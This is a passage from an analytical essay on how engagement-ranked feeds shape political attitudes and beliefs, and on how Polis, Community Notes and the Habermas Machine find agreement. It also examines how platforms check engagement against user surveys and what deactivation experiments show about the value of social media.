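The evidence that the two groups differ is fairly strong, though a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other wouldn't prove it on their own. On an index of all the political attitudes, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If switching off had undone this, the index would have fallen by the same amount, but it rose by about 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

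Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persisted because the algorithm changed whom people followed. For You showed more posts from conservatives and political activists, and cut news organisations' share of posts from about 27 to 11 percent. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Many long-time users of For You had probably followed such accounts before the experiment began, and they kept seeing the posts after switching the algorithm off.

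Under Elster's test, a preference that survives a return to the old conditions is more likely to reflect learning. The test is hard to apply here because switching off the algorithm didn't restore the old conditions. People kept following the accounts it had led them to follow, so the experiment can't show whether they had learned something about Ukraine or were still responding to a one-sided selection of posts. A conservative shift doesn't by itself mean that people moved closer to or further from their interests, but it does mean that a poll of X users partly measures the effects of the feed.

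The two groups may also have reacted differently because they were different kinds of people. Users had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues couldn't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger desire for control. Only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates for switching the algorithm on are imprecise. For example, the true effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points.

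The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that ranking by engagement could favour other political views in other countries. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán adds that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over longer periods.

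### Experiments that found no change

In the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the results says that people then used the platforms less and saw a different amount of political content. The change had no significant effect on hostility between parties or on other political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms found that people saw a lot of content from like-minded sources, but this had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

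The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes either. Meta's ranking may never have influenced people's politics, or its earlier influence may have persisted through the accounts they followed. An experiment that switched ranking on for new Meta users could help distinguish these explanations. It might still find no effect, since Meta's platforms and X differ in their content and their owners' aims.

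When people stop using a platform for an experiment, they also stop seeing the accounts they follow. In 2018, taking a break from Facebook reduced political polarisation. During the 2020 election, a similar break appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Another experiment moved posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, which switching the whole algorithm on or off had not done. Feeds can therefore influence these feelings, but experiments that change many kinds of content at once may not detect the effect.

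### What people think others find acceptable

A feed can also change people's beliefs about one another. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues studied this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third reduced the influence of extremely active users, showed fewer toxic posts and favoured constructive discussion.

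The engagement feed showed roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. They also thought other people found toxic posts less inappropriate than those people actually did, and the researchers had not expected an error in that direction.

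These mistaken beliefs would create a feedback loop if they changed what people posted or rewarded. For example, users who think that nobody else minds toxic posts might stop objecting to them, which would make the posts look even more acceptable. This would resemble the preference falsification that Kuran described, but in the experiment the engagement feed had no significant effect on how people posted, liked or shared. Eight weeks may be too short for an effect to appear, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may differ elsewhere.

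Users of the third feed saw less toxic content than those on the engagement feed and judged more accurately what others found acceptable. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more. Brady and colleagues' feed changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from limiting the most active users, removing toxic posts or promoting better discussions.

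## How Polis, Community Notes and the Habermas Machine find agreement

Ranking a feed by engagement can favour divisive posts. Polis, the platform Bowling Green used, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, instead use *bridging*, which selects items supported by people who usually disagree. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, is also designed to find common ground, but it drafts the statements itself and picks one by simulating an election.

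Polis and Community Notes assume that a statement represents a group if people who are otherwise unlike each other endorse it. Revel and Pénigaud call this the bridging hypothesis. Such agreement may deserve more trust than an ordinary majority, because people on one political side often rely on the same sources and so make the same mistakes, like the jurors who watched the same footage. People who rely on different sources are less likely to share a mistake, though both sides may still believe something false, as most Americans in Caplan's survey did about foreign aid.

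### How Polis scores a statement

A Polis organiser asks a question and supplies some opening statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reports a median of 23 opening statements across 119 conversations. Participants can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to one another. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes Polis co-founder Colin Megill giving two reasons for this design. He says most people on social media read without writing, so a system based on clicks collects views from more of them. Removing replies also leaves a simple table of people and statements, which a computer can analyse.

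Polis processes this table in four steps.

1. It records each "agree" as 1, each "disagree" as −1 and each "pass" as 0, and fills the blanks with the average vote on that statement.
2. It finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most, and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. This method is called principal component analysis.
3. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups, so that members are as close as possible to the centre of their group. To choose the number of groups, it compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other one.
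4. It estimates each group's approval of each statement and multiplies the estimates together.

The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, calls the result group-informed consensus:

score = the product, over all groups, of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes an approval rate of 50 percent and stop one or two votes from producing a rate of 0 or 100 percent.

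Suppose a town has a group of 900 people and a group of 100, and everybody votes on two proposals for the town centre.

| Proposal | Approval among the 900 | Approval among the 100 | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close it to cars | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.195 |
| Close it to cars on Sundays | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

Without the added 1 and 2, the first score would be 0.19. Sunday closure scores higher although far fewer people support it, because the large group's support for full closure can't make up for the small group's opposition. The rule prevents a majority from winning by size alone, but it gives members of the small group much more influence than members of the large one. One more supporter of full closure among the 100 would raise its score by about 5 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for one more among the 900.

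### How the groups change the result

The score depends on where Polis draws the lines between groups. The next table uses the same votes on the same two proposals. In the second row, Polis divides the 900 into three groups that vote alike on the town centre but differ on other issues. In the third, the town disagrees mainly about schools, so Polis splits it into two halves, and the original large group makes up nine tenths of each.

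| Groups that Polis finds | Score for full closure | Score for Sunday closure |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.195 | 0.36 |
| 300, 300, 300 and 100 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 500 and 500, divided over schools | 0.76 | 0.36 |

Full closure wins in the second and third rows although nobody has changed their vote. When the majority counts as three groups, a proposal with 60 percent support everywhere has its score reduced four times, once for each group. Some bridging rules rank statements by their lowest approval rate in any group. Such a rule would still favor Sunday closure by 60 percent to 20 if the 900 were split, but dividing the town by its views on schools would switch the rule's choice to full closure too.

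The votes in real conversations can also be grouped in different ways. Polis starts each update from the groups it found last time, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing, though he doesn't claim that the new groups are better. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that principal component analysis was designed for data other than agree/disagree votes, and that some people may be far from the centre of their own group.

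Polis also influences which statements collect votes. Its intended formula gives a statement with ten agreements 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. A few early passes can keep a statement from being shown much for a long time, much as early downloads strongly influenced how songs fared in Music Lab. A software bug disabled this formula between March 2025 and July 2026. Organisers also affect which statements get votes. In conversations where new statements kept arriving, they rejected about 45 percent of those that participants submitted.

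### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from politics

On X, contributors can write notes that correct a misleading post or add context to it. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows the note to everyone if it scores well enough. X doesn't sort raters into groups. It uses matrix factorisation to place raters and notes on a single scale, which it works out from the ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core formula:

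predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The rater's position on the scale is f_u and the note's is f_n. If both lean the same way, their product is positive, and the model attributes that part of the rating to politics. A note needs a helpfulness score (i_n) of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

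For example, suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and 90 left-wing raters are at −1 on the scale while 10 right-wing raters are at 1. All the left-wing raters call a note helpful and all the right-wing raters call it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but the model can fit every rating by giving the note a helpfulness of 0.2 and a position of −0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The note fails both tests. Another note, which 80 percent of each side call helpful, averages only 0.8 but gets a helpfulness of 0.5 and a position of 0, so it passes both.

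A single scale can represent only one divide. If raters also disagree by country or religion, a note may appear to bridge a divide when it doesn't. This is one reason *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model with more dimensions.

The full model also pulls helpfulness scores toward zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note that would otherwise score 0.5 then needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This protects X from publishing notes because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but many notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte found 178,783 unpublished notes whose ratings were good enough but too few. Of the older ones, 44 percent received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

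### How accurate, fast and common the notes are

X published about 11 percent of the notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, by which time most misleading posts have passed their peak. In an earlier study, De and colleagues found that X never showed a note on 91 percent of the posts with a proposed note.

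The evidence that Community Notes are accurate is encouraging but narrow. In a 2024 study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Other experiments found that small, politically balanced crowds could match professional fact-checkers. But vaccines are unusually well researched, and contributors on X choose which notes to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports the system's clearest failure, which is that most misleading posts with accurate notes never display them.

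Laprevotte tested whether X could safely publish more notes. His rule approves a note if its support is stronger, and its opposition weaker, than that of at least five notes X has already published, with some extra safeguards. Adding this rule to X's own would have published 35,945 more notes. Laprevotte judged their quality using ratings from people X had shown notes to at random. These people rated the added notes helpful about 86 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the notes X published. The current threshold therefore excludes many notes that a broader group of users finds useful, though a helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is accurate.

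In Laprevotte's tests, publishing more notes also made it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier for them to get their chosen notes published. One established account could suppress 24 percent of the notes it targeted under X's rule, but only 6 percent when Laprevotte's rule was added. Five accounts working together could get 4 percent of their chosen notes published under X's rule, and 18 percent with the added rule.

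AI programs have been able to submit Community Notes since July 2025. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, an AI-assisted format that X introduced in February 2026. Human ratings still decide which notes appear, so extra drafts won't help much unless people also rate more notes.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine in 2024. It works with small groups and takes written opinions instead of votes.

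1. Up to five people privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A counting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the drafts that do best.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
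6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements and repeats the simulated election. The participants rank the new drafts, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The counting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. If one draft beats every other by a majority, it wins. If the victories form a circle, the method gives more weight to the larger ones. In the maximal lottery example, where a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, the Schulze method picks a because c's win over a was the narrowest.

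This is a form of majority rule, not bridging. If three people slightly prefer one draft and the other two strongly dislike it, that draft can still win. Only the drafting and the critiques can protect those two. An earlier version from 2022 instead chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, which accounts for strength of feeling but requires comparing it between people.

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators. Revised statements won more approval than the originals, and groups were less divided afterwards. DeepMind's researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British public.

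They also measured whose opinions the statements reflected, by converting the texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. The initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the critiques, minority opinions counted for more than their share. One likely explanation is that people who disliked the first statement had more to criticise. The extra weight counteracts majority amplification and would be desirable where the minority has more at stake, but the system doesn't measure stakes. Textual similarity is also an imperfect guide to influence, because a statement can describe a minority's concerns at length without conceding anything.

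The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison is weak evidence about how professionals would do. The groups were also very small, and a statement that has to satisfy thousands of people may be much vaguer. Predicted rankings can misrepresent people just as predicted votes can, but here participants rank the leading drafts themselves, so they can correct some of the errors.

### Whether the agreement is real

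Connor argues that Polis and its experiments with language models create "illusions of consensus". In her view, people reach consensus by discussing concrete problems together, whereas Polis treats it as a pattern already present in their votes. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in the Netherlands, told her that his group had tried Polis once and stopped. He said Polis had identified consensus among statements that had no meaningful connection.

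Connor's main example comes from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green, in 2018. Small and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, gave material from it to Anthropic's language model Claude and asked for new statements likely to win consensus. One read "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". She compares these with the ten statements written by residents that had the most agreement. The residents wanted more competition between internet providers, less influence for developers, and a rule barring officials from voting on projects they have a personal connection to. They made demands of the local government, while Claude's statements were mostly about what "we" should do.

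This comparison is strong evidence that asking a language model for consensus can remove the substance from people's demands. It is weaker evidence against Polis, which collected the residents' specific demands and doesn't currently use language models. Small and colleagues never showed Claude's statements to residents, so nobody knows whether residents would have agreed with them. The concern still matters in practice, because Bowling Green's organisers used a language model to condense the results of the 2025 exercise.

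Part of the dispute is about the word "consensus". The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes the aim as "common ground or rough consensus", and Polis also shows participants where the groups disagree. In one case, people voted 509 to 23 for keeping officials with a personal connection out of decisions. But those voters may not have heard the arguments, and they might not accept the same compromise over a particular project. This is a reason to follow Revel and Pénigaud in letting such results inform debate but not settle it.

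Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine treats preferences as formed outside deliberation. Participants write and vote alone, and never have to justify their views to one another. The machine collects their preferences and searches for the text that will best satisfy them, but deliberation should also help people work out what to want. The machine also always produces a statement, so a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom DeepMind named the system, thought that people in a debate should be open to agreement but didn't have to reach it.

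Participants' views did move closer together, so their preferences were not fixed in practice, and Palomo Hernández accepts that the process may prompt private reflection. But people can be persuaded by a well-written statement without having heard a good reason for it, and the experiments can't easily distinguish this from learning. One advantage of working alone is that participants who never meet have less reason to hide unpopular opinions. The objection about forced agreement is harder to answer, because an election among drafts always has a winner. Organisers could at least publish how many people endorsed the final text and what the others objected to.

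### Whether bridging favours bland statements

A statement that nobody could object to scores well under any bridging rule. On Polis, a platitude with 95 percent approval in each of two groups scores about 0.90, compared with 0.36 for the proposal to close the town centre on Sundays. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) similarly notes that a highly approved opinion may be one that everyone takes for granted.

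The 2018 Bowling Green conversation produced both platitudes and substantial proposals. One of the most popular statements, with 656 votes to 20, was that new developments should take traffic into account, which commits people to very little. The rule about officials with a personal connection was almost as popular and much more demanding. Bridging therefore doesn't exclude substantial proposals, but the score alone isn't enough to tell them from platitudes.

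*Probably Approximately Consensus* proposes considering how much an issue matters in the debate. In a simple version, participants would also mark the statements they consider important. If 10 percent marked the platitude and 50 percent marked Sunday closure, multiplying each statement's score by its share of marks would give 0.09 and 0.18, and Sunday closure would win. Organisers would have to limit the number of marks, or people could mark everything they agreed with.

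Bridging can also overlook what matters most to a minority. In the earlier example of 100 people, suppose the forty badly need option B and the sixty all vote against it. B will score close to zero, and so will A if all forty oppose it. Bridging works well when both groups can accept a compromise, but it gives little guidance when their interests conflict directly.

### Giving each group its share of the statements

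Organisers often need a short list of statements rather than a single winner. They can then include some that only one group supports, and use a proportional rule to decide how many each group gets. One such rule is *justified representation*. If organisers choose k statements for n people, it requires that in every group of at least n/k people who all approve some statement in common, at least one member approves something on the list.

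Suppose the town wants a list of ten statements, and the 900 and the 100 approve of entirely different ones. Choosing the ten most popular would leave the 100 with nothing. Under justified representation, any 100 people who agree on a statement have a claim to representation, so the list must include something the small group supports. But the rule would also allow one statement from the large group and nine from the small one. *Balanced justified representation* prevents this by assigning the same number of people to each statement and, as far as possible, giving people statements they approve. The large group then gets nine statements and the small group one. If the list had only five places, a group would need 200 people to have a claim, and the 100 could again end up with nothing.

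*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared these rules with others on data from Remesh, in which between 105 and 307 Americans answered each of six questions about protests. The researchers counted people as unrepresented if they approved none of the selected statements. They also tested a new version of the balanced rule that avoids near-duplicates where possible.

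On the two most controversial questions, choosing the most popular statements represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Popular statements tended to share supporters, so each one added to the list represented few new people. Bridging did better but usually left more people unrepresented than the proportional rules. The new rule typically had the largest advantage on lists of two or three statements. On longer lists, a method that spread its choices across the range of opinions sometimes beat the older proportional rules.

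Bridging still found the statements with the broadest support across political groups, as it was designed to do. It suits an organiser who wants a proposal that both sides can accept, while a proportional rule suits one who wants to show officials the range of opinion, including conflicts. The bridging rule in this comparison also required information about people's politics, which proportional rules don't need.

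Most of the votes in the Remesh data were predictions, which Hafid and colleagues converted to yes or no. They therefore repeated the comparison, without bridging, on complete votes from the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly. The proportional rules again represented more people, except on one-statement lists, where popularity did best. These groups had just five members and five opinions each, so they can't show how the rules would perform in a large consultation.

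Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that asked participants whether they felt represented, which none of the tests above did. In its nationally representative sample, people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

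## Checking engagement signals against what users say and choose

Venkat's trial tested summaries by asking people whether they felt represented. Researchers can test engagement in a similar way, by checking how well it predicts a second measure that is probably closer to people's interests, such as an answer to a direct question or a choice with money at stake. The audits by Milli and Epstein and their colleagues did this with users' judgements of tweets and their reported values. A mismatch means that the two measures can't both be good guides to people's interests, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

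When engagement is the only measure, it is easily treated as evidence of its own value. In September 2026, with Australia planning to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, Instagram head Adam Mosseri said that a chronological feed makes the average user's experience "much worse". *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (Schoon, 2026) quotes his reasons: brands and publishers drown out friends, people miss more content, and they spend much less time on the platform. Users could confirm or deny the first two. The third counts against chronological feeds only if time spent measures how good the experience is, and in the example of the two selves, the user who watched for 6 minutes was better off than the one who watched for 14.

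### Meta's survey of Reels viewers

Facebook's Reels feed shows each user a personalised series of short videos. In January 2026 Meta described how it checks whether these videos interest people. Every day it asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Meta weighted the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who responded, and converted them to yes or no. It then compared the results with the labels produced by its earlier rules for inferring interests, and trained a new model to predict the answers.

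Meta reported three measures. *Precision* is how often users agree when a method labels a video a match. *Recall* is the share of users' matches that the method finds. *Accuracy* is the share of all labels, match or non-match, that are right. Together the figures imply that users called about 39 percent of the videos matches, and they can be used to calculate how a method labeled a typical 1,000 videos.

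| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Matches found, per 1,000 videos | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Other videos wrongly labelled as matches | 191 | 151 |

The earlier rules were barely better than chance. Labelling videos at random would give a precision of about 39 percent, only nine points lower. Labelling every video as not matching the user's interests would be right 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. Social Media Today reported that Meta's match with users' interests had risen from 48.3 percent to more than 70, but this compares the earlier precision with the later accuracy. Precision rose by 15 points and accuracy by 12.

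The new model still relies heavily on behaviour, because its inputs include the main system's predictions of what each user will do. Meta used the survey to train it on which behaviours tend to go with interest. Meta's records therefore contained more information about people's interests than the earlier rules extracted, and part of the problem was how the company interpreted engagement. Even so, more than a third of the videos that the new model labels as matches do not match the user's interests. The test also covers only videos the feed had already selected, so it cannot identify videos that would have suited people better but were never shown.

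Meta then modestly boosted videos when the model predicted high interest and demoted those with low predictions. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and Meta says people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

The better ratings are the least surprising result, since Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same question. A different question, such as whether people were glad they had watched, would have been a more independent check. Engagement also rose, which is welcome if the videos really did improve, but it meant Meta never had to choose between the two measures. Meta counts each use of the model as a success because it improved user retention, so it's unclear what the company would have done if people had liked the videos more but come back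 less.

### Questions that predict whether people return

Other Meta researchers looked for a survey question that predicts whether users will return. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three questions on users of a large video feed in 18 countries, asking each one right after a randomly chosen video. They measured how much the answers to each question improved the predictions of a model that already used people's past behaviour to predict whether they would come back and watch videos the next day.

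| Question added to the model | Answers collected | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It also raised correct predictions from 73 to 76 percent for people with little recorded behaviour. The researchers then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to move videos up or down the feed for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error almost as large. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent and reports of content fell by 1.36 percent.

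Using retention to validate a survey is partly circular. Retention is itself behaviour that platforms record and profit from, so a survey question that predicts it well may only be a better way to forecast engagement. Someone who opens an app every day out of habit, and wishes they didn't, can truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. That answer would improve the prediction without showing whether the habit is good for them.

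The two questions that did not predict return asked whether a video was worth the time and whether it matched the person's interests. The first is close to what a person would ask on reflection, and Meta uses the second for Reels. They may be poor questions, but it is equally possible that people return for reasons other than having spent their time well. In that case, a platform that kept only the questions that predict return would discard the most useful ones.

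The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because people's ratings of different kinds of content on the return question correlated at 0.63 with their ratings on the "worth your time" question. Intending to return therefore partly reflects judged value. Return visits may also be a better signal than viewing time, as the two-selves model implies, but someone who will eventually quit in disgust may still come back tomorrow. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that next-day visits and a two-week experiment don't establish any longer-term value to users.

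### Why answers can mislead too

Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks and views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as sparse but high-quality, on the grounds that they directly reflect true satisfaction. In *USM* (2024), TikTok researchers use in-feed surveys mainly to learn what people dislike, because ordinary signals contain little negative feedback and recommenders therefore rely on positive feedback.

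In both cases, as at Meta, a model has to predict everyone else's answers from a few people's. Surveys therefore still have the problems of preference inference, especially if people with unusual tastes rarely answer.

Short questions are also vague. Meta found that a video's match with someone's interests depends on its sound, style and mood as well as its topic, so two users may give the same answer for different reasons. Ron is interested in pneumonia, so he could truthfully say that a video recommending the wrong drug matched his interests a great deal. He would be reporting his curiosity rather than what would serve him. Bakhshi and colleagues checked how people understood their question by having eight Americans think aloud as they answered. Seven could reliably tell it apart from the other two questions, which is reassuring but provides little evidence about users in the other countries.

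The form of a question also matters. In an earlier poll, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, people rated each way of ordering a feed separately. Seventy-six percent called a chronological feed good, and 48 percent said the same of an algorithmic one. The two figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent approved of both. A platform could quote the 48 percent to show that its users are fairly content with algorithms, while a campaigner could quote the 76 percent to show that they want something else.

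*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. It resembles the preference falsification that Kuran described, except that people may also be trying to impress themselves. A user who says they want serious news and then watches celebrity gossip may have a self-control problem or may never have wanted serious news very much, and the gap between what they say and what they watch looks the same in both cases.

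Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to get around this by asking people to design a feed for somebody else. They first gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and told them to react naturally. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on what they would like in an ideal feed. Most coins went to reliable sources, but participants had engaged about as much with unreliable sources as with reliable ones.

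The researchers interviewed 20 people who had engaged with a kind of low-quality news that they gave at most one coin. Each chose a fictional user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. These feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than randomly assembled feeds did. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. Participants also found them more satisfying.

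The political mix differs from what Milli and colleagues found. When they ranked tweets by what readers wanted for themselves, the ranking removed much of the content from the other political side. People may be more broad-minded when choosing for others. The pool also mattered, since Kim and colleagues had deliberately filled it with posts from both sides.

Designing for someone else gives people less reason to make their own habits look better, but it also changes the question, since what a young conservative ought to read may not be what the participant would be glad to have read. Kim and colleagues deliberately asked for judgements about how feeds should work, not personal tastes. Their study is therefore better evidence of the standards young people would set for a feed than of how well such a feed would serve them. The two opening tasks also differed in time pressure, so some of the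 gap may come from comparing a rushed reaction with a considered one. The researchers interviewed only people with a gap, so the 20 interviews can't show how common it is.

### Heavy users and the algorithm

Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 percent to 26 in 2026, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 percent to 38.

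Like matrix factorisation, a platform that learns from behaviour can favour the users who supply the most data. It could therefore satisfy its heavy users while moving away from what the wider public says it wants. Some of that would be reasonable, since heavy users have more at stake in how the feed works.

Their preference has several possible explanations. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more. The algorithm may serve heavy users better because it knows more about them. Heavy users may also have got used to it. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) describes the most frequent users as adapting to the algorithm and even learning to appreciate it. In Elster's terms, this could be either learning or adaptation, and one poll can't show which.

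Age probably explains part of the difference. In another YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 percent to 30, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 to 16. But Generation Z, roughly the adults under 30, made up only 29 percent of heavy users in YouGov's figures. If Generation Z heavy users split 51 to 30, the other heavy users would have to split evenly, at about 41 percent each, to match the overall result, which is far from the 57 to 16 split among older adults in general. This calculation is rough, because the polls may define heavy use differently and opt-in polls are often unreliable about young adults, but it suggests that heavy use goes with a liking for algorithms at other ages too.

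Letting people choose their feed would provide better evidence than asking them about it. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that in November Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with an algorithm feature, and that campaigners want British users to have to opt in to recommendations. The default will affect the results. If few people change the setting, users will appear to prefer whichever feed the platform starts them on, algorithmic or chronological.

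### Paying people to leave

Economists often measure how much people value a product by the payment they would accept to give it up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) went further and had a randomly chosen group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people became less politically polarised, spent less time online, and spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and reported greater well-being.

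Afterwards they used Facebook much less than before, and the reduction lasted. They also valued access to it less. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures may overstate what people gain from Facebook.

This is close to the evidence needed in the case of Elster's farm labourer, since the participants had lived with and without Facebook and were free to go back. Their earlier use seems to have been a poor guide to how they would feel without it. But a month away may have broken a habit without teaching them anything, and someone who drifts away from Facebook out of a new habit is no more clearly acting on their interests than someone who stays out of an old one. The rise in well-being suggests that participants did learn something, but they also knew less about the news, which a happier person might not notice.

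### When people would pay for everyone to leave

Each person who left Facebook in that experiment still had friends using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked what people would choose if others left too. They surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram in summer 2023.

The researchers used a method that gives students a reason to answer honestly. Each student states the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate for four weeks, and a random draw then sets the offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated amount, the student gets the full offer and deactivates. Otherwise, nothing happens. Suppose a student needs at least $50. If they ask for $70 and the offer is $60, they miss a deal that would have left them $10 better off. If they ask for $30 and the offer is $40, they have to deactivate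 for $10 less than they need.

Bursztyn and colleagues first asked students about deactivating alone, then about deactivating when the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the university to do so for money. Finally, they asked whether students would want a deactivation of all participants, including themselves, and what they would give up or need to be paid for it. The table shows the results for active users.

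| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others are leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Almost all TikTok users (92 percent) would quit alone only if paid, yet most would have paid to have everyone quit, themselves included. These answers are consistent because the first compares using TikTok with being the only one off it, and the second compares it with a situation where nobody uses it. If nobody using TikTok counts as zero, students on average value using it along with everyone else at −$24. They value being the only one off it $55 lower, at −$79. So the average student is better off staying while others do, but would be better off still if everyone left.

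Engagement data can't show whether users would prefer a world without TikTok. Clicks, viewing time, return visits and even the $55 all reflect what a person does while everyone else keeps using the app. Even a perfectly rational user with complete self-control would make the same choice as the students, return every day and truthfully say that they intended to. In an interview with Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t* (2023), Bursztyn raised the possibility that using social media is painful but "less painful than being the one who's not using it". When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

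People who don't use TikTok leave no engagement data, but it affects their interests too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that including non-users raises the average amount students would pay for a campus-wide deactivation from $24 to $43.

The students may have been expressing disapproval of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. As Sen pointed out, people don't always choose for their own benefit, and a student might pay to improve their classmates' lives. To test for such disapproval, the researchers ran the same experiment with map and navigation apps. Users on average wanted to keep these apps, for themselves and everyone else, so a general dislike of phones or digital products can't explain the result, though a specific dislike of social media could.

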